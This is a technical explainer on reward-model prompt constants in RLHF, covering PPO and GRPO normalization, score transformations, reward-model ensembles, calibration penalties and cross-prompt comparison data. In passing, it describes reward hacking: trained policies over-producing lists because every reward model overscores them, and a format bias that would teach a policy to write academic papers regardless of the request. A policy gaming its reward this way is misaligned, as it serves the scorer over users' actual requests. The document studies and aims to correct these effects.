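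Subtracting each prompt's mean reward before standardizing over the batch removes the prompt constant. This requires at least two responses per prompt, which is one reason to sample several responses for each of a few prompts rather than one response for each of many prompts.

### Is PPO invariant to the prompt constant?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, can work with a single response per prompt. It trains a second network, the value function V, to predict the final score from the prompt and the tokens so far. PPO uses these predictions as the baseline, so the prompt constant cancels only once V has learned it.

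*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that PPO can make different updates for two equivalent reward functions. If V starts the same in both cases, adding c(x) to the score changes the advantages, and therefore the update, even when the responses are identical. The paper proposes an alternative, P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and multiplies the update by the difference between their scores, so c(x) cancels from the start.

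A PPO setting called λ determines how far the final score spreads back through the response, and therefore how much of the constant reaches each token. With no discounting, the constant raises the advantage of a token k places before the last one by λ^k · c(x). If V is 10 points too low and λ = 0.95, the last token's advantage rises by 10 points and that of a token 20 places earlier rises by 3.6.

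Because of this decay, a token that continues the response for another 20 tokens receives 3.6 of the extra 10 points, while the token that ends a response is always last and receives all 10. PPO therefore wrongly favors stopping early while V is too low, and continuing while V is too high. This effect doesn't average out, because the extra amount depends on what the policy writes. With λ = 1, every token gets the same extra 10 points, which adds noise but doesn't favor short responses.

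The theorem is correct but narrower than the phrase "PPO is not invariant" suggests. Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant only if equivalent reward functions produce identical updates on a fixed set of responses. A plain policy gradient without a baseline fails this test too, although its average update is the same for all equivalent reward functions. The theorem also assumes that the initial V is the same for each of these reward functions. If a developer adds c(x) to the initial predictions of V as well as to the scores, PPO's updates do not change.

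How long the disturbance lasts depends on whether V can learn the constant. If the constant depends on the prompt's topic or length, V can learn it and should predict it better on new prompts as training goes on. If the constant were an independent random number for each prompt and training used each prompt once, V could never predict it. But c(x) comes from a reward model, which is itself a network that reads the prompt, so another network can probably learn much of it.

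The experiments in the paper don't show whether a prompt constant disturbs PPO training in practice. Wu and colleagues compared P3O with PPO on summaries of forum posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data. In the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. But P3O also has no value function and clips its updates differently, so the result doesn't show that invariance was the reason. The researchers didn't add a prompt constant to the scores and train PPO again.

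The closest thing to that test is an ablation by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained a model with PPO after subtracting a reference value for each prompt from its scores, which yields an equivalent reward function. Performance was the same as with the raw scores, so PPO's lack of invariance made no visible difference in at least one realistic run that was long enough to converge. The test covered one task and only the constants already in the reward model, so a much larger constant might still do harm.

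### Clipping the updates

PPO usually takes several steps on the same batch and stops pushing a response's probability once it has risen or fallen by a set fraction, often 20%. With this clipping, a prompt constant can remove the training signal completely instead of only adding noise to it.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses with correct advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, and training samples one of them and takes enough steps to reach the limit. Sampling the better response raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Sampling the worse one lowers its probability to 0.4, which also leaves the better one at 0.6.

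If V is 10 points too low, the advantages are 10.5 and 9.5. Both are positive, so training raises the probability of whichever response it samples to 0.6. The better response ends at 0.6 half the time and at 0.4 half the time, for an average of 0.5, so on average the policy does not improve. Without clipping, the better response would get a slightly larger update, and this difference would add up over many batches. Clipping removes the difference because both updates stop at the same limit.

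The cancellation argument requires every response to receive the same multiple of its slope, so it fails when clipping sets the slope to zero for only some responses. On the first step after sampling, no probability has moved, so no clipping occurs and the argument still applies. Real PPO runs often take only a few steps per batch and fall somewhere between these two cases. Batch standardization poses the same risk because it can make a prompt's advantages all positive or all negative.

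### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO avoids these problems by centering rewards within each prompt, which removes the prompt constant. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the prompt scale a(x) and changes how much each prompt contributes to training.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* called this effect a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that omits the division. Bay and Yearick calculate the size of the effect for tasks where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The GRPO update for the prompt equals this standard deviation times a contrast between the correct and incorrect answers. Without the division, the update equals the standard deviation squared times the same contrast.

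In a group of eight, an even split has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a seven-to-one split has 0.331. If the contrasts are the same size, the evenly split prompt moves the policy 2.3 times as much as the lopsided one. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces that ratio to 1.5. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes GRPO as loudest on prompts that are almost decided. This is true of the odd answer out, because the division increases the size of its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65, but the evenly split prompt still has the larger total update.

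For large groups, the division changes the objective from the success rate p to 2 · arcsin(√p). Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% then counts 1.9 times as much as raising another's from 50% to 55%. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for one language model. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time accounted for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. These shares assume very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, they were 14.3% and 17.0%, because most groups for very easy or very hard problems have eight right answers or eight wrong ones and contribute nothing.

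In the same simulation, the quarter of problems that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Each simulated policy had a single parameter per problem, so this is not evidence about how a language model generalizes. Part of the lead may come from the larger steps that the division produces. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, in groups with one correct answer, leaving out the division shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly 3 for groups of eight and by up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. A fair comparison has to tune the learning rate for each method.

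Reward models raise a further difficulty because their scores are not limited to 0 and 1. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as for scores of 13, 3, 3 and −7. Noise in the reward model's second decimal place then has as much influence as a large difference in quality. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make the updates unstable.

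*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, dividing preserves only the sign of the gap between their scores. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. The researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on questions from opinion surveys. Dividing made no clear difference with two responses per prompt and gave slightly worse results with four, so they used undivided advantages for all their methods.

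Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix other flaws in the group mean either. Some methods discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since these contain no contrast. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the average success rate among the remaining groups of eight is 17.6%, so the group mean is too high a baseline for hard problems. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division only rescales this bias.

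Whether to divide scores learned from preferences by their spread on each prompt depends on why the spread differs between prompts. The cause could be rater precision or quality, and raters' choices alone aren't enough to tell which. Right-or-wrong rewards have no unknown prompt scale to correct, so the decision depends on how much weight a developer wants to give the hardest and easiest problems.

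### Transforming the scores

Batch standardization subtracts and divides by the same numbers for the whole batch, so it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A nonlinear transformation, such as a cap or a logarithm, can change those relative sizes, depending on the prompt constant. If a developer caps scores at 5, scores of 1 and 0 stay the same, but 11 and 10 both become 5, which erases the preference between them.

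Wang and colleagues had a good reason for using a nonlinear transformation. Suppose one response beats a reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference. But their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the second response rather than the first by about 10. A reward model's errors could easily be larger than the true difference, and training would then amplify those errors.

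Their solution starts from the idea that a response is good if it beats the reference. They replace the score with the logarithm of the probability of winning that comparison,

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. In the example, training now multiplies the odds by only 1.01. Far below the reference, u rises almost one for one with the score, and far above it, u is nearly flat. Training therefore concentrates on responses that are still poor.

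Adding c(x) to all the scores also raises r_ref(x) by c(x), so u doesn't depend on the prompt constant. Without the reference, it would. The table shows what happens to scores of 1 and 0 if a developer adds a constant and then applies log σ without using the reference. The last column assumes β = 1 and an even reference policy.

| Constant | Scores | Gap after log σ | Probability of the better response under the best policy |
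|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9, −10 | 0.9999 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.380 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 11, 10 | 0.00003 | 0.500 |

All three rows fit the preference data equally well, but training would improve the policy most for the prompt with the lowest scores and not at all for the one with the highest.

Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as references for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and trained a small model to predict the 85th percentile of the scores. They report that training with the full transformation gave better results than training on raw scores at every level of KL divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model. It also reduced answering in lists and telling people to consult a professional, two habits that had earned high scores without being much use.

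Log σ without a reference gave worse results than raw scores. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: that a fixed zero is arbitrary when the prompt constants are unknown, and that zero may be too high or too low a threshold. The experiment doesn't separate them, but varying prompt constants would make the threshold too low for some prompts and too high for others.

Subtracting a reference response's score removes the arbitrary constant, but the best policy then depends on the choice of reference response, even with the same preference data. This doesn't happen when training uses raw scores.

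### Combining several reward models

Developers often combine reward models, either to measure different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or because models trained for the same purpose may make different mistakes. Each model has its own prompt constant.

Adding scores from different reward models is safe. If one model's scores rise by c1(x) and another's by c2(x), the sum rises by c1(x) + c2(x) for every response, which is again a prompt constant. The same holds for averages and weighted sums, as long as the weights are the same for all responses to a prompt.

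Taking the minimum score across reward models lets a prompt constant in one model change which response wins. Suppose one model gives two responses scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The minimum is 0.4 for the first response and 0 for the second, so the first response wins. Subtracting 5 from both of the second model's scores makes them −4.6 and −4.4. These are now the minima, so the second response wins. Neither model's predicted preferences have changed, but even best-of-n now picks a different response, although prompt constants don't affect it when it uses a single model.

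Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out this problem for the minimum and the median. It also affects another cautious rule they tried, which subtracts the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean. With two models, this rule gives the minimum.

To give the models a common zero, they added a penalty to the training of each reward model,

η · (r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))²,

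where η is a small positive number. (The published formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximizes, which would drive the sums away from zero, so the sign is presumably a misprint.) For scores of 11 and 10 with η = 0.01, the penalty is 4.41. Moving the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 reduces it to zero without changing the gap or the Bradley–Terry loss. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, includes the same penalty as an option called center_rewards_coefficient and recommends a value of 0.01.

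If a prompt has a single pair, the penalty doesn't conflict with the preference data, because the data determine the gap between the two scores and the penalty determines their sum. With overlapping pairs, the penalty can't bring every sum to zero. If labellers compare y1 with y2 and y2 with y3, and the gaps are fixed at 1 and 1.5, the penalty is smallest when the two sums are 1.25 and −1.25. Because these sums aren't zero, the penalty also pulls the scores slightly closer together.

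A common zero makes the minimum reproducible, but not necessarily right. In the example above, the penalty would give the two responses scores of 0.5 and −0.5 in one model and −0.1 and 0.1 in the other. Their minimum scores across the models are −0.1 and −0.5, so the first response wins. If we instead set the second response's score to zero in both models, the scores become 1 and 0 in one model and −0.2 and 0 in the other. The minima are then −0.2 and 0, so the second response wins. Both normalizations are consistent with the data, so a developer who takes a minimum needs a reason for the choice of zero.

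Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, combining five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs. The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Prompt constants can't explain this, so the models must have ranked the responses differently.

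On summaries of forum posts, responses chosen by the average of five models from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single model. The differences between ways of combining models were small. The average usually did about as well as any, and the minimum did worse overall. The average is also the only one of these rules that never depends on prompt constants, so the riskier rules offered little benefit. The paper doesn't compare results with and without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the common zero contributed.

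Combining models did not prevent reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the scores. After training for helpfulness, about half of the responses were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. All five models scored lists too highly, and no choice of prompt constants would have corrected this.

Wang and colleagues' transformation is another way to combine reward models. If a response's chances of being helpful enough and harmless enough are independent, the sum of its transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that it is both. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum would treat them as equally good. The transformed scores favor the first, because its probability of beating the reference on both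 qualities is 0.81, about 1.8 times the second's 0.446. Separate references for the two qualities replace weights, since lowering one reference makes that quality easier to satisfy and shifts training towards the other.

Researchers later looked for ways to get the benefits of several models with less computation. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some attach several scoring layers to one shared network, and others average the parameters of separately trained reward models. Averaging produces a single model with one constant for each prompt, so there are no separate zeros to align.

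## What sets the prompt constant in a trained reward model?

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't depend on the prompt constant, but a trained network still gives every response a score, so it has some constant for each prompt. This constant comes from the network's initial weights and from comparisons on other prompts, and both leave patterns in it. These effects are easiest to see by following the weights of a linear reward model through training.

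### A linear reward model

Suppose we describe each prompt and response by a list of features φ(x, y), such as the number of errors or the topic, and compute the score as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Each training step on a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r changes the weights θ by

α · σ(−gap) · (φ(x, y_c) − φ(x, y_r)),

where α is the learning rate and the gap is r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r). The weights therefore move only along differences between two responses to the same prompt.

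A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as whether it asks for code, has the same value for both responses. The preference loss depends only on the difference between their rewards, so it never changes that feature's weight. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. If each step removes 0.1%, a weight that starts at 0.2 falls to about 0.07 after 1,000 steps.

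Training does assign weights to features that differ between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one feature counts errors, and labellers prefer the response with one fewer error 73.1% of the time. Training gives this feature a weight of −1. Two answers to a travel question with 0 and 1 errors then score 0 and −1, and two attempts at a hard proof with 3 and 4 errors score −3 and −4. The average score is −0.5 for the travel question and −3.5 for the proof, although nobody compared a travel answer with a proof.

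In general, a prompt's average score is θ · φ̄(x), where φ̄(x) is the average of the features over its responses. Comparisons within prompts determine the weights, which in turn set every prompt's average score, so a comparison on one prompt can change the average for another. Suppose all weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and a labeller picks the error-free travel answer. The weight on errors moves to −0.05, which lowers the average for the travel question by 0.025 and the average for the proof by 0.175.

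This happens only because the prompts share features. If every response had its own adjustable score, each training step would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so each pair's average would stay at its initial value throughout training.

### When the level would mean something

The linear model scores the proofs 3 points below the travel answers. This is a real difference in quality only if an error matters equally for every prompt and nothing outside the features makes responses to one prompt better than responses to another. In particular, an error-free travel answer and an error-free proof have to be equally good.

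The preference data can't confirm this. Counting errors relative to the prompt's average fits the data just as well, and gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts. A linear model could produce these scores with a positive weight on the prompt's average number of errors. But this average is a prompt-only feature, so if its weight starts at zero, it stays at zero. The values −0.5 and −3.5 therefore come from the model's features and starting point, not from anything labellers said about the two prompts.

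The assumption is at least plausible for errors, but much less so for length. Suppose labellers prefer longer responses to the same prompt, and the model learns a weight of 0.5 per 100 words. An 800-word essay gets 4 points for its length, and a 20-word answer to a factual question gets 0.1. The essay prompt's level is then 3.9 points higher, even if the other user wanted exactly 20 words.

A developer can partly check the assumption by estimating the weights separately for each kind of prompt. If an error lowers the score by 1 point in travel answers and 0.2 in poems, using a single weight for both is wrong. Equal weights would support the assumption but not prove it, because the size of the deduction also depends on how reliably raters notice the error, and because adding a constant to every poem's score doesn't change the deduction.

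### Neural networks

Most reward models end in a linear layer, so part of this argument applies to them. The score is w · h(x, y), where h is the network's internal state at the last token and w is a vector of weights. Hong and colleagues show that the updates to w are in the direction of h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r), as in the linear model. In the four models they examined, the length of w stayed close to its initial value of about 1.

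Developers usually start w at random, so a reward model has different constants for different prompts even before training. Suppose the internal states for responses to two prompts have 3,072 dimensions and are 50 units apart. A random w of length 1 gives them scores that typically differ by 50/√3,072, or about 0.9. Similar prompts tend to have similar internal states, so they start with similar constants even though w is random.

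The analogy fails because training also changes h. A network can learn features that combine the prompt and the response, such as "an error in a proof", and can change its representation of a prompt as a side effect of fitting something else, so we can't prove that prompt-only features keep their initial weights in a real network. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that ordinary reward models learn preference strength only by generalizing from one comparison to another. A prompt's level depends on the same kind of generalization, and the data contain even less to correct it.

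### Predicting a prompt's average score

If the constants depend on the content of the prompts, a prompt's average score should be predictable without seeing any responses. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. They note that the average score is not identified under the Bradley–Terry model, so it might have been unpredictable even in principle.

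The researchers took 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. Three reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored the responses, and the researchers averaged each set of 32 scores. They then used a separate, off-the-shelf network to convert each prompt into 1,024 numbers, and fitted a linear formula (a linear probe) to predict the average score from those numbers. They fitted the probe on half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

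The table gives R², the share of the variance in the test prompts' average scores that the predictions explain. Each cell shows the lowest and highest values among the five language models. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the category's mean.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
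| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

For the OpenAssistant reward model, a simple formula that uses only the prompt explains about half the variance. Some of this comes from differences between prompt categories. If two equally large categories differed in their average by twice the standard deviation within each, a formula that used only the category would have an R² of 0.5 overall and zero within each category. Here, R² is lower within categories than overall but still well above zero, so the formula also captures finer differences. The InternLM reward model shows almost no such structure in mathematics or instruction following.

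Sampling noise explains little of the remaining variance. Even if scores varied as much within prompts as between them, averaging 32 responses would allow an R² of 0.97. The rest could come from structure that a linear formula misses, unpredictable behavior by the language models, or constants that are idiosyncratic.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations for the predictability, which they call speculation. The first is that preference datasets contain many prompts and few responses to each, which may push a network towards a single scale for all prompts, similar to the linear model, where all prompts share the same weights. The second is that some responses, such as refusals, get low scores whatever the prompt, which gives different prompts something in common.

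Refusals could set the prompt constant if they scored the same for every prompt, say −3. If a typical travel answer beats a refusal 99% of the time, it must score 4.6 points higher, or 1.6. If a typical proof beats a refusal 80% of the time, it must score 1.4 points higher, or −1.6. These scores are comparable only if refusing is equally bad for both prompts. Refusing can't be equally bad for all prompts, since it may be the best response to a request for a weapon and the worst response to a request for a recipe.

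Being able to predict a prompt's average score with a probe doesn't show that the average measures quality, because adding a constant to each prompt's scores can raise or lower the probe's R² without changing the preferences the reward model predicts. Suppose the average scores have a variance of 1 and the probe explains half of it. If we add a constant that is a linear function of the probe's inputs, unrelated to the original scores and with a variance of 99, R² rises to 0.995. If we instead add an independent random number to each prompt, with a variance of 9, R² falls to 0.05. We can conclude from the measured values that these networks did not settle on random constants, but not whether a prompt with a high average has better responses or just a topic that the network scores higher regardless of quality.

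### Choosing a model for each prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used the predictions for routing, choosing a language model for each prompt before any model has answered. They fitted a separate probe for each of the five models. The router picks the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for the model's size. They evaluated routers by regret, which is how far the chosen model's average score falls below the best model's.

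The router did better than always using one model or choosing at random. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. With GRM-2B, the category rule had slightly lower regret at one point, but at a higher cost. Zooter, a more complex router that trains a single network to predict which model will win, performed about as well.

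These results are good evidence that the probes detect real differences between language models, at least as the reward model scores them. They are not evidence about the prompt constant c(x), because it raises every language model's average score on a prompt by the same amount and so cancels when the models are compared. If the five probes use the same training prompts, adding c(x) to the scores they learn from changes all their predictions for a given prompt by exactly the same amount, even if the probes predict c(x) badly, because a linear probe's predictions are linear in those scores. The router's choices therefore don't change.

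The prompt scale doesn't cancel in this way, because the router compares a score gap with a cost. In the earlier example, the arithmetic question and the essay had equal true gaps but fitted gaps of 2 and 0.5. If the larger model's extra cost counts as 1 point, the router will use that model for the arithmetic question but not for the essay.

A further test replaced the reward model with an answer key for 12,000 multiple-choice questions, scoring correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. The router performed nearly as well as the rule that was given each question's category. A prompt's average score in this test is a success rate, so its level is meaningful, but that meaning comes from the answer key and doesn't apply to scores learned from preferences.

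### When the constant attaches to a format

In routing, every response to a prompt has the same constant. A network may not keep the constant the same across responses, because its score can depend on anything in the prompt or the response. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the network can tie a prompt's constant to the usual format of that prompt's responses instead of to the prompt itself.

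Suppose that in the training data, every response to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper, and every response to a request for a brief is a brief. The two responses in a pair then always have the same format, so the loss is the same whether a network adds 4 points when the prompt requests a paper or when the response is a paper. The two networks give the same scores to all the training data. Their scores differ when a policy answers a request for a brief with a paper, because only the network that rewards the response's format adds the 4 points. Even if that network deducts 1 point for ignoring the request, the paper scores 3 points higher than a brief would. Reinforcement learning with that network would then teach the policy to write papers whatever the user asks for.

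In the linear model, such a bonus could come from features that accompany a format, such as length and technical vocabulary. A format that never varies within a prompt gets no learned weight of its own, but these features do vary within other prompts. If labellers reward them there, academic papers will score highly. The earlier theorem about prompt constants still holds, but only for responses that comparisons link. A paper written in answer to a request for a brief has no such link to the briefs, so its score has its own free constant.

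To correct the bias, Wang and colleagues propose Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC). A second linear layer reads the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt and outputs an estimate C of the prompt's average score. Training adds the penalty

η_c · [(r(x, y_c) − C)² + (r(x, y_r) − C)²]

to the Bradley–Terry loss, with η_c = 0.05 in the main experiments. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives the score minus C, so C serves as a baseline.

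This explanation of the method has a problem. The network processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of the prompt can't depend on the response. C is therefore strictly a prompt constant, and subtracting it can't change the ranking of two responses to the same prompt. In the example, it would lower the scores of the paper and the brief by the same amount. If PBC changes the ranking, the cause must be the penalty's effect on the rest of the network during training.

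The penalty pulls the two scores together, because even with the best possible C it equals η_c times half the squared gap. With η_c = 0.05, the gap for a pair on which all labellers agree settles at 2.13 instead of growing without limit. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the sum of the two scores doesn't shrink the gap for a single pair.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt–response pairs covering 20 requested formats and used it to train reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The ordinary reward model gave very high scores to technology articles, and PBC brought the average scores of the formats closer together. In one example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary model scored a technology article higher than an advertisement (−3.01 versus −3.15), while the PBC model scored the advertisement higher (−4.19 versus −5.76).

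This example is weak evidence of a harmful bias. The ordinary model's gap of 0.14 corresponds to a preference probability of only 53%. In another published example, a request for a journal entry about the night sky, the ordinary model ranked the technology article last of five, and PBC moved it up to third.

The researchers also trained reward models on a general preference dataset and used them to train policies with PPO. LPBC is a version of the method that also corrects for length.

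| Test | Ordinary reward model | PBC | LPBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 43.82 | 43.84 | 45.94 |
| DROP (reading) | 29.53 | 31.61 | 31.57 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.65 | 30.99 | 32.04 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 36.57 | 38.50 | 38.75 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.67 |
| Reward model accuracy, chat | 89.66 | 73.97 | 88.24 |
| Reward model accuracy, harder chat | 41.89 | 34.43 | 45.39 |

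PBC alone improved the policy's scores on reading and truthfulness, barely changed its score on knowledge, and slightly lowered its scores on reasoning and conversation. It also lowered the reward model's accuracy on chat by almost 16 points. LPBC beat the ordinary reward model on all five policy tests, but it also corrects for length, so we can't attribute the gains to removing the prompt's bias. None of these tests measures whether a policy writes in the format the user requested, which was the original complaint. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty lowers the reward model's accuracy and that they can't guarantee correct rankings for responses in unusual formats.

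### Scores that hardly depend on the prompt

A network that rewards papers wherever they appear is partly scoring the response independently of the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. They took pairs of responses from its training data and replaced their prompts with randomly chosen ones. The gaps between the two responses' scores still centered around their original values, so a large part of each gap had little to do with the prompt.

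Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the responses, and a prompt-related part, which is the remainder. The prompt-free part is the number d for which σ(gap − d) averages one half over the prompts that could have produced the pair. If three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 2 and 1, then d is 2, and the prompt-related parts are 1, 0 and −1. If the gaps are 6, 0 and 0, the mean is 2 but d is only 1.08, because one extreme gap affects d less than it affects the mean. When only one prompt could have produced the responses, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, because there is no other prompt to compare it with.

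They then changed the training to focus on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and leave the others for later. In one test, they built a dataset in which labellers had preferred the longer response 80% of the time. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with the changed training. With 8-billion-parameter models and a large public dataset, the change raised accuracy from 72% to 82%. The researchers caution that a reward model's score may not be a sum of two such parts.

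The decomposition concerns gaps, so it doesn't directly describe a prompt's level, but it is relevant to where the level comes from. If a reward model's score were entirely prompt-free, a response would get the same score under every prompt, and all responses would share a single scale. Each prompt's level would then be the average score of the responses to it, as in the linear model. Such a scale would be useless for judging answers, since a well-written soup recipe would score as highly for a question about prime numbers as for a request for soup. A shared scale across prompts can therefore be a sign that the reward model's scores depend too little on the prompt. Mao and colleagues did not measure whether training against prompt-free gaps also makes the levels less predictable, but this would be worth testing.

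### Penalizing the average score of a batch

Another way to influence the level is to add a penalty during training. Hong and colleagues were concerned with overfitting rather than with comparing prompts. They found that training with the Bradley–Terry loss makes the lengths of the internal states vary more and more, and they proposed batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which adds

λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

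to the loss. This penalty fixes one zero for the whole model, not one for each prompt. If a batch contains one pair with scores of 11 and 10 and another with scores of −10 and −11, the average is zero and so is the penalty.

Different batches contain different prompts, though, so their averages fluctuate. For random batches of B pairs, the expected penalty is λ times the squared overall average plus λ/B times the variance of the pair averages. The penalty therefore pulls the levels of different prompts together, but only weakly. If half of all pairs score 11 and 10 and the other half −10 and −11, the expected penalty with 64 pairs per batch and λ = 0.001 is about 0.0017. Under Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty, it is 4.41 for every pair.

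Hong and colleagues explain BSR as a penalty on extreme scores and give a gradient for each response that is proportional to its own score. But the gradient of the published formula is the same for every score in the batch. The benefit they found may be real, but the published formula doesn't support their explanation of it.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. For 8-billion-parameter models, adding the penalty with λ = 0.01 raised accuracy on the hard pairs, which differ only subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered accuracy on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% and 70.0%). With λ = 0.001, a policy trained on the resulting scores wrote much shorter responses than one trained without the penalty, and its win rate on a test that corrects for length rose from 8.41% to 9.02%. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models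 for text and images, tried a similar penalty on the sum of the chosen and rejected scores, with weights of up to 0.1, but left it out of the default training setup.

All of these tests compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't show whether a penalty makes levels more meaningful. A strong enough penalty on each pair would give every prompt an average score near zero, including prompts that the language model answers badly.

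## What data would make scores comparable across prompts?

A penalty or a normalization sets a reward level for every prompt but adds no evidence that the level is right. That evidence has to come from judgments that would change if all the responses to a prompt got better. Developers can collect such judgments by asking people to compare responses to different prompts, rate each response on a scale, or accept or reject each response.

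| Judgment | What unlimited data determine | What zero means | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that link all prompts | Every gap between scores | Nothing, because one constant is still free | Raters apply one standard to different tasks |
| Ratings | Each response's average rating | A point on the rating scale | A grade means the same for every prompt |
| Accept or reject | Each response's log odds of acceptance | People accept the response half the time | The threshold is the same for every prompt |

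### Comparing responses to different prompts

In the example with two prompts, the responses to A scored 2 and 1, and the responses to B scored 0.5 and −1. Comparisons within each prompt determine only the gaps of 1 and 1.5. If labellers also compare the better response to A with the better response to B, and 60% prefer the response to A, the gap between these two responses is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to all four scores, so if A's scores are 2 and 1, B's must be 1.595 and 0.095.

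If comparisons already link the responses within each prompt, making scores comparable across n prompts takes n − 1 comparisons between responses to different prompts, chosen so that they link all the prompts. On a web page about their work, Sun, Shen and Ton compare the problem to ranking young soccer players who only play against others from their own city. Local matches produce a ranking for each city, but comparing players from different cities requires matches between cities.

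Further cross-prompt comparisons test whether a single scale fits the data. In the example, A now scores 0.095 and the other prompt's worse response scores 1, so the model predicts that 71% of labellers will prefer that response to A. If only half of them do, no choice of prompt constants can fit all the data.

Cross-prompt comparisons can also determine the prompt scale. In the earlier example of an arithmetic question and an essay, the true gaps were both 1, but the fitted gaps were 2 and 0.5. Suppose the arithmetic answers are truly worth 3 and 2, the essays are worth 2.5 and 1.5, and raters compare arithmetic answers with essays at a precision of 0.4. The log odds that raters prefer the better arithmetic answer to the better essay are then 0.2. Swapping in the worse essay raises the log odds to 0.6, and swapping in the worse arithmetic answer instead lowers them to −0.2. Both swaps change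 the log odds by 0.4, so the two gaps are equal. This works only if raters are equally precise in every comparison between these two prompts.

With limited data, the arrangement of the links also matters. If 100 labellers judge an evenly matched pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2. Linking 100 prompts in a chain, with 100 judgments per link, gives a standard error of about 2 for the gap between the two ends. If labellers instead compare one response to each prompt with the same anchor response, the standard error of the gap between any two prompts is 0.28. The anchor has to be of middling quality, because votes against a very good or very bad one would be nearly unanimous and give poor estimates of the gaps.

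### Better labels or a common scale?

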